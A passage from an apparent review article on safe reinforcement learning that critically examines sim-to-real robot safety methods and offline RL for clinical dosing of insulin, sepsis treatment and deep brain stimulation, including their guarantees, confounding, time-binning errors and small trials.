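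As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and on Unitree's Go1, a four-legged robot. The car had to reach a goal in an arena with three obstacles. Hitting an obstacle incurred a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy, so a crash at speed counted far more than a light touch. Leaving the arena also incurred a cost. Each policy had five trials on the car or ten on the Go1.

With ordinary domain randomization, the policies met the budget in simulation but far exceeded it on both real machines. SPiDR's policies met it on both. On the car, SPiDR's policies also earned more reward, because the policies from ordinary randomization often drove too fast and overshot the goal. On the Go1, the two methods earned similar rewards, and both earned less than in simulation. The team repeated the Go1 test with PPO, another common RL algorithm, in place of SAC, and again only SPiDR met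 the budget.

The Go1's cost was 1 at each step in which any joint entered the outermost quarter of its range, because excessive joint movement can make the legs hit each other and cause a fall or serious damage. The test is therefore evidence about collisions between the robot's own legs, not with obstacles such as people or furniture.

The team also tried RAMU, an earlier method for keeping policies safe when the simulator is wrong. On the Go1, RAMU's policies followed the commands in 12 ± 4.8 per cent of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR's policies never fell. The comparison probably understates how well RAMU can perform, because it was trained in a single simulator without domain randomization. As and colleagues think this is the main reason it failed, and suggest that combining RAMU with domain randomization might work better.

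Two simpler remedies also failed. In a simulated version of the car test, widening the randomized throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not bring the cost within the budget. On the real car, training with a stricter budget reduced the cost, but not enough. When the training budget was zero, the algorithm could not find a policy that met it. A stricter budget also makes a policy cautious everywhere, whereas SPiDR makes it cautious mainly where the simulators disagree.

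The gap between SPiDR and ordinary randomization was large on two very different machines, so it is unlikely to be luck. The absolute level of safety is much less certain. At 95 per cent confidence, the true failure rate could be as high as 26 per cent after ten trials without a failure, and as high as 45 per cent after five.

### When the guarantee holds

As and colleagues prove that a policy trained with a large enough charge will meet the budget on the real robot. The charge has to be at least as large as the true mismatch term, and simulated data can't confirm that it is. Their proof limits the largest mismatch, with high probability, to:

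C₁v + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n

The last two terms shrink as the designer adds comparison simulators, but ε doesn't. It limits how far the real robot's behaviour can be from the average of the simulators, and the designer has to assume its value or measure it on the robot. The proof also assumes that the simulators' predictions always vary by at least some minimum amount.

Different simulators can make the same wrong prediction. Suppose a designer trains a robot arm to hand parts to a person, and varies the friction and the load across simulators but gives every simulated person the same slow movements. The simulators' predictions will differ for the arm but not for the person. If real people move suddenly, the penalty for working close to someone's head will then be too low.

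In six simulated tasks, As and colleagues used a simulator with different settings or more detailed physics as a stand-in for reality, so they could measure the true gap between it and the training simulator. SPiDR's penalty for disagreement among simulators exceeded that gap every time, though only barely for a walking humanoid. SPiDR met the constraint in all six tasks, while ordinary randomization violated it in all of them. This is good evidence that disagreement is a useful warning sign, but it covers only the kinds of mismatch that the team simulated.

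Tests on the real robots also influenced the choice of λ. As and colleagues recommend starting with a value that makes the charge about as large as the cost, then lowering λ in runs on the robot until the measured cost is close to the budget. On the car, the lowest positive value they tried, 45, still met the budget. They argue that the first run is safe if the initial λ is large enough, so later runs only improve performance. This is reasonable, but the designer has to judge from experience what is large enough. A policy tuned this way is also no longer strictly zero-shot, because the tuning uses test-time interaction.

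Even if all the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the expected total cost, not each run.

### Checking each change to the policy

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) presents RSGF-RL, a method that checks policy updates during training, whereas a safety filter checks the robot's actions before it takes them. PPO first computes a proposed update. RSGF-RL then estimates whether that update would use up the remaining safety margin too quickly and, if so, replaces it with the closest update that would not.

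The rule resembles the condition for a control barrier function. Let V be the amount by which a policy exceeds its safety limit, so that a negative V means there is a margin to spare. If the estimates are exact and the updates are small enough, then:

V(next policy) ≤ (1 − αh) × V(current policy)

Here h is the step size of the update, and α sets how fast the margin may shrink. With a margin of 0.04 and αh = 0.5, the next policy must keep a margin of at least 0.02. A policy that starts within the limit therefore stays within it throughout training, which Lagrangian methods do not guarantee.

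The assurance is only approximate when it relies on estimates from a limited number of runs, and the experiments weakened it further. Mestres and colleagues wanted to limit the probability of any breach during an episode (to 10 per cent for the humanoid). Training directly on that limit tended to stall, possibly because breaches gave the algorithm too little information, so they limited total cost instead. Without discounting, the limit on cost implies the limit on probability, but they trained with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. Over the 500 steps of a humanoid episode, their formula gives an upper bound of about 3 on the probability of a breach, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

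Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments did not meet some of the theory's assumptions, including the required number of runs per update. They add that the policies were safer in practice than the guarantees imply. The test results therefore support RSGF-RL more than the proofs do.

The team trained policies for Unitree's G1, a humanoid robot, and for a Crazyflie, a drone about 10 centimetres across. While squatting, the humanoid had to keep the base of its body at least 40 centimetres above the floor. While crawling, it had to keep its base and head below 20 centimetres. A third policy had to keep it from leaning or sinking too far while walking. The drone flew to a target that changed every five seconds, while some obstacles moved at random and others moved towards the drone. It had to stay at least 10 centimetres from the obstacles and the edge of the arena.

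All this training took place in simulators. The crawling policy alone used about 790 million steps, equivalent to six months of continuous crawling by one robot. Mestres and colleagues measured the violation rate, the share of episodes with at least one breach, over five training runs for each method. RSGF-RL had a lower rate than ordinary PPO on the walking, squatting, crawling and flying tasks, and earned a comparable reward to PPO on walking and flying. On squatting, it was safer than both CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO, and it earned more reward than CPO and about as much as the Lagrangian version.

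PPO with a well-chosen penalty did about as well as RSGF-RL at squatting, but the right penalty varied greatly between tasks. When Mestres and colleagues increased the drone's penalties for approaching and hitting obstacles, PPO's training became unstable. They acknowledge that more careful tuning might have helped. Still, a designer can't count on making a policy safer just by raising the penalty.

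Mestres and colleagues report that RSGF-RL's own settings needed little tuning for the drone, but one of them, α, was 5,000 times as large for the drone as for the humanoid. Applying the method to a new robot may therefore still require some tuning.

The policies then ran on the real robots with no further learning. The drone avoided two approaching obstacles and stayed inside the arena, and the humanoid carried out its movements. These runs were demonstrations, and the violation rates come from training in simulation. The demonstrations show that such policies can transfer to a real humanoid and drone, but they don't measure how often the transfer fails.

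### Practising on the real robot

Hu and colleagues' SLAC instead trains the robot on its tasks in the real world and uses simulation mainly to limit what the robot can do there. They built each simulated scene in less than 20 minutes from ready-made objects. In these rough simulators, the robot learned a set of reusable movements without being given a particular task. Each part of the command that selects a movement mostly controls one thing, such as where the base goes, where the camera points or whether the robot touches the table.

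The first stage included penalties for large or abrupt actions, collisions and excessive force. In the second stage, the set of movements stayed fixed, and the real robot learned from its camera and joint sensors which ones to use. The penalties are soft constraints, so the set may still contain unsafe movements. But restricting the robot to this set stops it from trying random motor commands, as many RL methods do at first.

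The robot practised for 50 minutes on each of four tasks. Hu and colleagues compared SLAC with RLPD and with SERL, which learns from scratch on the real robot. Each cell in the table shows the number of successes in ten test runs after training, followed by the number of safety violations during practice.

| Task | SLAC | SERL | RLPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whiteboard | 9 successes, 1 violation | 0 successes, 8 violations | 4 successes, 34 violations |
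| Whiteboard with an obstacle | 8 successes, 4 violations | 0 successes, 22 violations | 2 successes, 37 violations |
| Table and tray | 9 successes, 0 violations | 0 successes, 6 violations | 3 successes, 26 violations |
| Sweeping rubbish into a bag | 7 successes, 0 violations | 0 successes, 9 violations | 0 successes, 33 violations |

SLAC caused 5 violations in 200 minutes of practice, compared with 45 for SERL and 130 for RLPD. Hu and colleagues also tested policies trained only in a simulator with domain randomization. These needed no practice on the robot, but they succeeded in only 8 of 40 test runs, while SLAC succeeded in 33.

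RLPD caused almost three times as many violations as SERL, even though it had simulated experience of the tasks. This may be because it had learned to move straight into contact in a simulator that represents contact poorly, while SERL's robot made too little progress on the tasks to cause as many violations. Experience in a simulator did not by itself make practice on the real robot safer. SLAC's low violation count can't be due to inactivity, because it also had the most successes.

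Four of SLAC's five violations happened in the task with an added obstacle, the closest of the four tasks to working beside a person. The total might therefore greatly understate the risk in a crowded room. SLAC also has no proof that violations will be rare in a new task, and its violation counts cover only training.

### A second simulator, and the limits of small trials

A team can also add a stage between the training simulator and the real robot. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) proposed this, and As and colleagues describe it as fine-tuning the policy in a more faithful simulator before deployment. A crash in the second simulator damages no hardware, and it can reveal that the policy relied on an error in the first. As and colleagues object to the computation the extra stage requires, and designed SPiDR to work without it. The second stage would also fail to reveal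 an omission if both simulators share it.

Trials on hardware can expose errors that every simulator shares, and a few trials are enough if the error is large. Five runs per policy showed that the race car's cost far exceeded a budget it had met in simulation. But ten trials will almost always miss a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs.

More trials would help only if they included the situations in which people get hurt. In most of the robot-related deaths that Layne confirmed in the US, someone was doing maintenance, whereas these experiments tested robots doing their normal tasks. Engineers could add a foam dummy that leans into the robot's path and repeat the test hundreds of times, repairing whatever breaks. A team testing an insulin policy has no equivalent outside the simulator, so it usually starts with records of what doctors and pumps have done.

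## Studies that learn and test on patient records

Trial and error on patients would mean giving some of them doses that nobody expects to work. Most teams applying RL to healthcare therefore never let a policy act on a patient during development. They train the policy on recorded treatment with offline RL, then use off-policy evaluation on the same kind of records to estimate how well it would have done. A hospital database can supply thousands of patients' records for both steps.

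*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviews 50 offline RL studies in healthcare published between 2016 and 2026. Of these, 45 tested their policies only on historical data, two used a simulator, and three included a prospective trial in people. For nearly all these policies, the case for safety depends on the records and on the method used to estimate the policy's performance from them.

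### The AI Clinician

The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which researchers at Imperial College London published in 2018. It recommends treatment for sepsis, in which a severe infection causes organs to fail. More than 40 per cent of patients with septic shock die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but they still disagree about the right balance between the two.

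*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes a system trained on 17,083 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from Boston. The researchers divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and assigned each block to one of 750 patient states. For each block, the policy chose one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, which gave it 25 possible actions. It received a reward if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and a penalty if the patient had died. Nothing else affected the reward, so a dangerous fall in blood pressure mattered only through its statistical link with death.

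The team then tested the policy on records from other American hospitals. Its estimated return was higher than the doctors', and mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations. But no doctor had treated a patient on its advice. The lower mortality may also reflect how sick the patients were, since doctors and the policy can easily agree on patients who need little treatment, and those patients are likely to survive.

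This is an example of *confounding*, in which some other factor affects both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose 100 patients look gravely ill to their doctors and another 100 don't, but nothing in the records distinguishes the two groups. A vasopressor lowers the risk of death from 50 to 40 per cent in the first group and from 10 to 5 per cent in the second. Doctors give it to 80 patients in the first group and 20 in the second. Of the 100 patients who receive the drug, 33 die, compared with 18 of the 100 who don't. The drug helps both groups, but an algorithm trained only on the records would learn to withhold it.

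Missing information can also lead to too much treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid lost through the skin and breath, which electronic records don't capture. A system might recommend more fluid for a patient who the doctor can see already has too much.

Another criticism is that few patient records match what the new policy would have done. A common kind of off-policy evaluation gives more weight to stays in which the doctors did what the policy would have done. A three-day stay contains 18 four-hour decisions. If the doctor and the policy agree on each one with 80 per cent probability, independently of the others, they agree throughout in only about 18 stays out of 1,000. If they agree half the time, they agree throughout in about one stay in 262,000, and MIMIC-III contains far fewer stays than that. The estimate can then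 depend on a handful of patients, even when the database is large.

Critics also objected to extreme doses. A policy that chooses the dose with the highest estimated return tends to favour doses that few patients received, because averages from small samples are more likely to be much too high by chance. If 80 per cent of patients survive on a given dose, there is a 33 per cent chance that the first five to receive it will all survive, giving an estimated survival rate of 100 per cent.

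*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) is a reply by the system's creators to a published critique by Jeter and others. It describes the original work as showing how RL could make useful recommendations "towards optimal treatment decisions". This claim is more modest than the title of the 2018 article, in which the AI Clinician "learns optimal treatment strategies".

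### Four hazardous decisions

Festor, Jia and colleagues, a team that included three of the original researchers, later examined the system's safety in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022). They used expert opinion and published research to define four hazardous decisions, covering too little and too much of each treatment. The table shows how often each situation arose among 984,269 data points from MIMIC-III, and how often the doctors then made the hazardous decision. Pressures are in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid a patient has.

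| Hazardous decision | Situation | Times it arose | Doctors' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | Mean blood pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 54% |
| Highest vasopressor dose, above 0.65 µg/kg a minute | Mean blood pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid | Mean blood pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | 661 | 54% |
| Highest fluid dose, above 240 mL an hour | Mean blood pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, more than 10 litres of fluid accumulated | 9,409 | 37% |

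Across a range of blood pressure thresholds, the original AI Clinician chose the hazardous option less often than the doctors did, though the difference was not statistically significant for withholding fluid.

Festor and colleagues then retrained the system, deducting 30 points, a number they chose by trial and error, whenever a recorded decision met one of the four definitions. Doctors had made hazardous decisions at 21,489 data points, or 2.2 per cent of the total. The original system recommended such decisions at 20,079 data points and the retrained one at 18,929, or 1.9 per cent. The retrained system's count was 12 per cent lower than the doctors', but the original system had already achieved about half of that reduction.

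The article calls these changes safety constraints, but a 30-point deduction is a penalty, and the retrained policy still made thousands of recommendations that its designers had labelled hazardous. One probable reason is that a system with only 750 patient states groups together people with different blood pressures and recommends the same dose for all of them. A safety filter could have blocked all of these recommendations, because each definition of a hazardous decision uses only recorded measurements and the proposed dose.

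Such a filter may reject some decisions that doctors were right to make. Festor and colleagues found that doctors more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise relatively well. Some dying patients also remained in the data, although the team had tried to exclude them. Patients with a certain type of brain haemorrhage may need abnormally high blood pressure, and a strict rule against high vasopressor doses would prevent that treatment.

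Off-policy evaluation gave the original policy a value of 99.5, the retrained one 90 and the doctors 0. Festor and colleagues point out that the penalties themselves would lower the retrained policy's value, and conclude that retraining preserved performance. They drew 2,000 new samples from the same records to check how stable the figures were. Resampling can reveal chance variation, but not errors that affect every sample, such as confounding. They did not assess what happened to patients after safe or hazardous decisions.

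### A penalty, a cap and a guard

More recent studies build limits into the policy from the start. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents GLUCOSE, a model trained on the records of 5,228 patients. It recommends an insulin dose each hour during the first day after surgery. It learns with conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of doses that are rare in the records.

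The model gains 0.2 points for an hour with glucose between 140 and 180 mg/dL and loses 1 point for an hour below 70. It also loses 0.001 times the square of the dose. Desman and colleagues intend this penalty to discourage large corrections, but it depends on the size of the dose rather than the change in dose. The penalty is 0.004 points for a dose of 2 units and 0.1 for 10 units, so it only mildly discourages large doses and doesn't guarantee anything about any particular dose.

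GLUCOSE also has a hard limit of 10 units an hour, a dose that doctors exceeded only 2.29 per cent of the time. If a patient needs more, a doctor has to decide. The limit guarantees that the model will never recommend 50 units, but 10 units could still be far too much for someone whose glucose is already falling.

In *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation*, Deng, Arao and colleagues (2026) trained separate controllers for six people with type 1 diabetes and used the patients' records to cap the insulin infusion rate at 0.09 units a minute, or 5.4 units an hour. According to the methods section, they based this cap on the highest rate recorded in any of the six. According to the results section, they doubled the highest recorded rate, so it is unclear how far the controllers could exceed what these people had received.

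The highest recorded rate is not necessarily safe. One person may have needed it after a large meal, but the cap allows that rate for all six people at any time, whatever they weigh. The cap limits the rate but doesn't account for insulin still active from earlier doses.

Both studies also penalize mild and severe lows equally. GLUCOSE subtracts 1 point for any reading below 70, and the artificial pancreas study subtracts 10 for any reading outside 80 to 180, so a reading of 40 is penalized no more than a reading of 65. A policy might therefore accept a few severe lows to avoid a larger number of mild ones.

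Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, instead use a "guardian" to keep a sepsis policy close to recorded treatment. The method has three main steps:

1. Draw a boundary around the combinations of patient state and dose that are well represented in the records.
2. Build a model from the records that predicts how a patient's state will change after each dose.
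3. Train the policy in that model, counting each step outside the boundary as a cost with its own budget.

Two further budgets limit how often the patient's blood oxygen saturation falls below 92 per cent and how often urine output falls below 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour. All three budgets limit expected totals, as in a CMDP, rather than what happens to each patient.

The theory guarantees that the policy stays inside the boundary for a set number of steps with a probability of at least 1 − δ − β, where δ allows for errors in drawing the boundary and β is the accepted risk of leaving it. A separate theorem covers the medical budgets, with a probability of at least 1 − 2β − 4δ. If δ and β are both 0.05, these minimum probabilities are 90 and 70 per cent. Both results apply to a boundary defined by a polynomial. The experiment used a simpler approximation, so the guarantees don't strictly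 cover the tested policy.

Without the guardian, the same algorithm almost never agreed with the doctors in tests on MIMIC-III records, and Yan and colleagues could not estimate mortality for its policy. With the guardian, the policy agreed with the doctors 55 per cent of the time and had an estimated mortality of 1.4 per cent, compared with 6.3 per cent for the doctors. Conservative Q-learning with the same guardian agreed 91 per cent of the time but had an estimated mortality of 5.5 per cent. The records provide less direct evidence for the lower estimate, because that policy agreed with the doctors much less often.

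Keeping a policy near recorded treatment prevents it from recommending doses whose effects nobody has seen, but the records also contain hazardous treatment. In the data that Festor and colleagues examined, doctors gave little or no treatment in more than half of the cases of very low blood pressure, so a guard based on those records would probably allow a policy to do the same. The policy could then repeat the doctors' decisions even if they were mistakes, or, if the doctors had good reasons that they didn't record, it may withhold treatment from a patient to whom those reasons don't apply. Yan and colleagues added the limits on oxygen and urine output partly because the records might include unsafe treatment.

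### What time bins do to the records

Doctors and nurses act when something happens, not at fixed intervals. Most RL software is designed for regular time steps, so researchers usually group the data into time bins. In the review by Frost and colleagues, 43 of the 50 studies used data processed into regular intervals, and only one of the others explicitly modelled irregular timing. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) found that nearly all RL studies of sepsis use the AI Clinician's four-hour blocks.

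A common rule is to pair the treatment in each time bin with the average measurements from the bin before. This prevents the policy from using measurements taken after the treatment, but it can reverse cause and effect. Suppose a patient's glucose is 110 mg/dL at 9:00 and 60 at 10:10. A nurse stops the insulin at 10:18, and by 11:30 glucose has recovered to 95. With two-hour bins starting at 8:00, the decision to stop insulin is paired with the earlier reading of 110. The reading of 60 that prompted the decision is averaged with the 95 and treated as part of the result, so glucose appears to have fallen from 110 to 78 after the insulin was stopped.

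Frost and colleagues measured how often grouping records into time bins reverses the apparent order of a glucose reading and the insulin change that follows it. In the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions, they found 39,342 high readings followed by more insulin and 2,049 low readings followed by less, with median delays of 14 and 8 minutes. Even with one-hour bins, more than 70 per cent of these pairs fell within a single bin, so their apparent order was reversed.

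The figure is so high because the delays are short. If a nurse responds after 14 minutes, the reading and the response will fall in the same one-hour bin about 77 per cent of the time and in the same four-hour bin about 94 per cent of the time. Responding quickly is good care, but it makes the reversal more likely.

### A trial with virtual patients

To find out whether these distortions matter, Frost and colleagues measured how each policy actually performed on virtual patients. They used 30 from the UVA/Padova simulator, 18 for training, six for choosing between versions and six for the final test. An RL policy trained to about 70 to 80 per cent of its best performance stood in for a competent but imperfect doctor. It made decisions at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours and generated 10 million steps of treatment data.

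The team made several versions of this dataset. One kept the original timing, one used two-hour bins, one used four-hour bins, and another treated every 10-minute step as a new decision. They trained three algorithms on each version, with 50 runs per combination. Behavioural cloning copies the recorded decisions, while conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning are designed to improve on those decisions while staying close to the data. The team then used the resulting policies to treat the virtual test patients.

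With the original timing, both forms of Q-learning clearly outperformed the simulated doctor. With four-hour bins, every policy did worse than the doctor whose records it had learned from, and up to 60 per cent worse than policies trained on the original data. Two-hour bins reduced performance less, but no policy trained on them beat the simulated doctor either.

The 10-minute version had a different problem. Its policies were trained as if they could correct the dose every 10 minutes, but in the test a dose might continue for two hours. Implicit Q-learning with this version still did modestly better than the simulated doctor.

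### Why the evaluation missed the problem

Frost and colleagues also checked whether off-policy evaluation would have warned them. They used *fitted Q-evaluation*, which trains a neural network, Q, to predict the total reward that will follow a given dose in a given state if the new policy makes all later decisions. For each recorded decision, the network's target is:

reward until the next decision + Q(next state, new policy's dose there)

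Suppose a virtual patient at 200 mg/dL receives insulin, the reward is 3, and the patient reaches 150 by the next decision. The new policy would choose a small dose at 150, and the network predicts a further reward of 12 from there. The target for the recorded dose is then 3 + 12 = 15. If future rewards count for less, the 12 is first multiplied by the discount factor. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network towards such targets across the whole dataset. It then averages the network's predictions for the policy's first doses over the patients' starting states.

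Unlike looking for matching stays, this method can learn from one recorded step even if the doctor's next decision differs from the policy's. But it relies on the dose having caused the recorded next state. In the example of the nurse who stopped the insulin, the binned record makes the cut in insulin appear to cause the fall in glucose. From enough records like that one, a policy could learn that more insulin prevents lows. Fitted Q-evaluation would learn the same false relationship from the same records and rate the policy highly.

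The estimates were reasonably accurate for policies trained on the original data or the 10-minute version, but far too high for those trained on the binned data. According to the abstract, the predicted returns were 1.5 to 3 times what the policies achieved. The results section instead describes a predicted improvement of 1.5 to 3 times, for policies that only matched or did worse than the simulated doctor. Either way, a team with only the binned records would have had seemingly good evidence for trialling a policy that made treatment worse.

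GLUCOSE used hourly bins, and Desman and colleagues compared it with doctors mainly by fitted Q-evaluation. By that measure, GLUCOSE outscored the doctors by 1.29 points at the hospital where it was developed, but the team had trained 200 models and chosen the one that did best on those same test patients. On records from other hospitals, the advantage was 0.39 points. Frost and colleagues didn't test hourly bins in the simulator, so we can't tell from their results how much of that advantage is real.

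Desman and colleagues also had clinicians review doses for 20 patients. Two endocrinologists proposed doses after seeing each patient's full record, and GLUCOSE's doses were closer to theirs than the treating clinicians' doses were. Two other specialists, who didn't know which doses came from the model, rated its recommendations at least as highly as those of human colleagues. These results don't depend on fitted Q-evaluation, and they are some evidence that GLUCOSE doesn't give grossly unsafe advice. But the reviewers still had to judge how patients would probably have responded to doses they never received.

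Frost and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. Their simulator records fewer kinds of information than a hospital does, which may make policies more sensitive to binning. The time between decisions was random, whereas doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse. They tested only algorithms that learn without building a model of the patient, and they studied irregular timing of decisions but not of measurements. The 60 per cent loss may therefore not carry over to real hospitals, but the reversed order of events came from real records.

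The simulated trial was too easy in that it had no hidden confounding. The simulated doctor based its decisions on information that was also in the dataset. Keeping the original timing made the estimates accurate under those conditions, but it can't recover a doctor's unrecorded reason for withholding fluid.

Shorter bins are a partial remedy. Sun and Tang compared bins of one, two, four and eight hours for sepsis, and policies with one-hour and two-hour bins performed best overall when they used a fixed model of the doctors' behaviour. The results changed with a different training method, and the comparison relied on off-policy evaluation on records. Shorter bins also divide the same stay into more decisions, which makes estimates that depend on agreement with the doctors less stable.

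### The first patients

If the records cause errors in both training and evaluation, more analysis of the same records may not reveal them. The policy's first real test is then its first prospective use on patients. The race car's first real runs were a similar test, but the failures there were only a few collisions with obstacles.

Desman and colleagues propose a silent deployment, in which the model makes recommendations that don't affect treatment, followed by a clinical trial. The silent stage can reveal missing data, software faults and obviously dangerous doses under real working conditions. It can't show how patients would respond to the model's doses, because they still receive the doctor's.

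The first patients to receive the policy's doses therefore need extra protection, even if the policy scored well on past records. A doctor can approve each dose, and the software can cap it based on the patient's current glucose and insulin on board. Nurses can check glucose more often than usual. The team should decide in advance how many episodes of low glucose would stop the trial, since the estimate of their frequency from the records may be wrong.

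## Trials in patients and volunteers

Frost and colleagues found three human trials, which tested insulin injections, brain stimulation and pelvic floor exercises. A wrong choice is much more dangerous with insulin injections than with pelvic floor exercises.

### A model that stands in for the patient

In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) present RL-DITR, a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, who usually still make some insulin but respond to it poorly. They trained it on records of almost 120,000 days of treatment for 12,981 patients at two Shanghai hospitals.

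Wang and colleagues first trained a *patient model*, a neural network that takes the patient's place while the policy learns. It divides each day into seven periods, before and after each meal and at bedtime, and works in a loop:

1. It condenses the patient's history, including glucose readings, drugs, laboratory results and symptoms, into a state.
2. The policy proposes an insulin dose for that state.
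3. The model predicts the next state, the glucose reading and the reward.
4. The policy proposes a dose for the predicted state, and so on for seven steps, or one day.

To plan a real patient's next day, the system keeps the ten most promising dose sequences at each step and finally picks the one with the highest predicted reward.

The plan can only be as good as the model's glucose forecasts. In tests on patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data, these forecasts were off by an average of 2.13 mmol/L, or about 38 mg/dL. If the model predicts a safe 105 mg/dL, an error of that size could mean the patient's actual level is 67 mg/dL, which is already hypoglycemic.

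The reward ranges from −1 to 1, and every glucose reading below 70 mg/dL scores −1. The reward therefore penalizes severe lows no more than mild ones, as with GLUCOSE, the heart surgery model.

A second term in training penalises doses that differ from those the patient's doctor gave. Wang and colleagues describe this as a way to guarantee safe states, but it is only a soft constraint. The policy's only fixed limit is its dose range of 1 to 40 units. Since 40 units at once could be far too much for many patients, doctors had to provide most of the protection.

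### From old records to the ward

Wang and colleagues tested the system in stages, and only the last two involved current inpatients. In the first stage, 15 doctors and the system each recommended doses for 40 past patients, and three specialists set the reference doses without knowing who had proposed what. The system's doses differed from the reference by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for doctors with four to seven years' experience, and 0.95 for senior doctors.

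The second stage used records from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Specialists compared the system's plan with the treating doctor's plan for the same patient and preferred the system's about 64 per cent of the time. When they repeated the comparison at least two weeks later, the figure was 66 per cent. This shows that the specialists' preference was stable, but not that patients would have done better on the preferred plans.

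For the third stage, the hospital built the system into the software its doctors use to prescribe insulin. Endocrinologists reviewed 40 plans for 20 patients at the bedside and used a plan only if they agreed with it. After working with the system for more than two weeks, they reviewed the plans again and adopted 77.5 per cent, clearly more than at first. Wang and colleagues interpret the increase as growing trust. That trust might be justified, but doctors can also become less critical of a system they use every day.

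### Sixteen patients

The final stage was a trial in 16 patients between June and October 2022. Each received doses from the system for up to five days. A doctor confirmed the doses twice a day and could reject any of them. The team excluded people with ketoacidosis, people awaiting surgery and pregnant women, among others. The patients ate standard hospital meals at the usual times, and their other diabetes drugs stayed the same.

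Mean daily glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 mmol/L in the last 24 (about 200 to 155 mg/dL). Time in range rose from 61.4 to 85.5 per cent, while time below 70 mg/dL barely changed, from 1.2 to 1.3 per cent. Nobody had a severe low, which the team defined as a reading under 40 mg/dL or an episode that required another person's help.

These results are encouraging, but the trial had no control group. The patients were in hospital because their glucose was too high, and regular meals and seven finger-prick tests a day would probably have helped under any competent doctor. When Wang and colleagues calculated how many patients they needed, they expected clinicians' own insulin adjustments to lower mean glucose by 2.5 mmol/L from about 11 mmol/L, which is as much as it fell with RL-DITR.

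The safety result is weaker still. None of the 16 patients had a severe low, but at 95 per cent confidence the true rate could be as high as about 17 per cent. Doctors also rejected roughly one in ten of the policy's recommendations. If those were the dangerous ones, the policy would have done worse alone, so the trial is evidence only about the policy under doctors' supervision.

### A randomised comparison

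A Shanghai team with some of the same members ran the closest thing to a randomised follow-up. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) assigned 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes to five days of treatment, either with an AI system called iNCDSS or by senior doctors with more than ten years' experience in endocrinology.

Patients in the AI group spent 76.4 per cent of the time in range, compared with 73.6 per cent in the doctors' group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 2.7 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.0. The trial was designed to show *noninferiority*, meaning that the new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. The margin was 6 percentage points, or about 86 minutes a day. The interval excludes a loss that large, but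 the system could still be slightly better or slightly worse than the doctors.

Time between 54 and 70 mg/dL was also similar, at 3.3 per cent with the system and 3.1 per cent with the doctors. Neither group had a severe low. With none among the 75 patients assigned to the system, the true rate could still be as high as about 4 per cent, but this is a much tighter bound than 16 patients can give.

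However, this trial can't count as a test of RL-DITR. Ying and colleagues describe their algorithm as AI-based rather than RL, and trace it to a different pilot study. They also began screening patients in October 2021, eight months before the trial of RL-DITR started. Their trial does show that software can recommend insulin doses about as well as senior specialists when a doctor reviews its recommendations every morning.

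Doctors accepted 752 of the 760 recommendations, or 98.9 per cent. The doses might nearly always have been right, or the doctors might have stopped checking carefully, in which case their approval gave patients less protection than the protocol intended. Researchers could test this by putting a few deliberately wrong recommendations into a training version of the software and counting how many the doctors catch.

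### A ceiling set by the clinician

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses from an implanted device. Standard devices stimulate constantly at one amplitude, which a clinician finds by trial and error. Too little stimulation leaves the patient slow or shaking, while too much drains the battery and can cause involuntary movements or slurred speech. In *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (2023), Gao, Feng and colleagues trained policies that adjust the amplitude every two seconds, and tested them on four patients.

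The policy used the last 20 seconds of *beta amplitude*, the strength of a brain rhythm that tends to rise when symptoms are undertreated. It chose an action a between 0 and 1, the fraction of the clinician's usual amplitude. The reward was:

−0.3a if beta amplitude then stayed below a threshold, and −1 − 0.3a if it did not

Full stimulation that keeps the rhythm down therefore scores −0.3, and half stimulation that does the same scores −0.15. Switching stimulation off and letting the rhythm rise scores −1. These scores reward the policy for saving energy only if beta amplitude, which reflects symptoms, stays low.

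Because a could not exceed 1, the policy could never stimulate more strongly than the clinician already had. This hard constraint on the action is more protective than a cap on insulin, because an insulin dose that was safe yesterday may be dangerous today if the patient skips lunch, whereas the patient already lives with the usual stimulation amplitude. The main remaining risk was too little stimulation, which brings symptoms back, but staff can correct this by restoring the usual setting.

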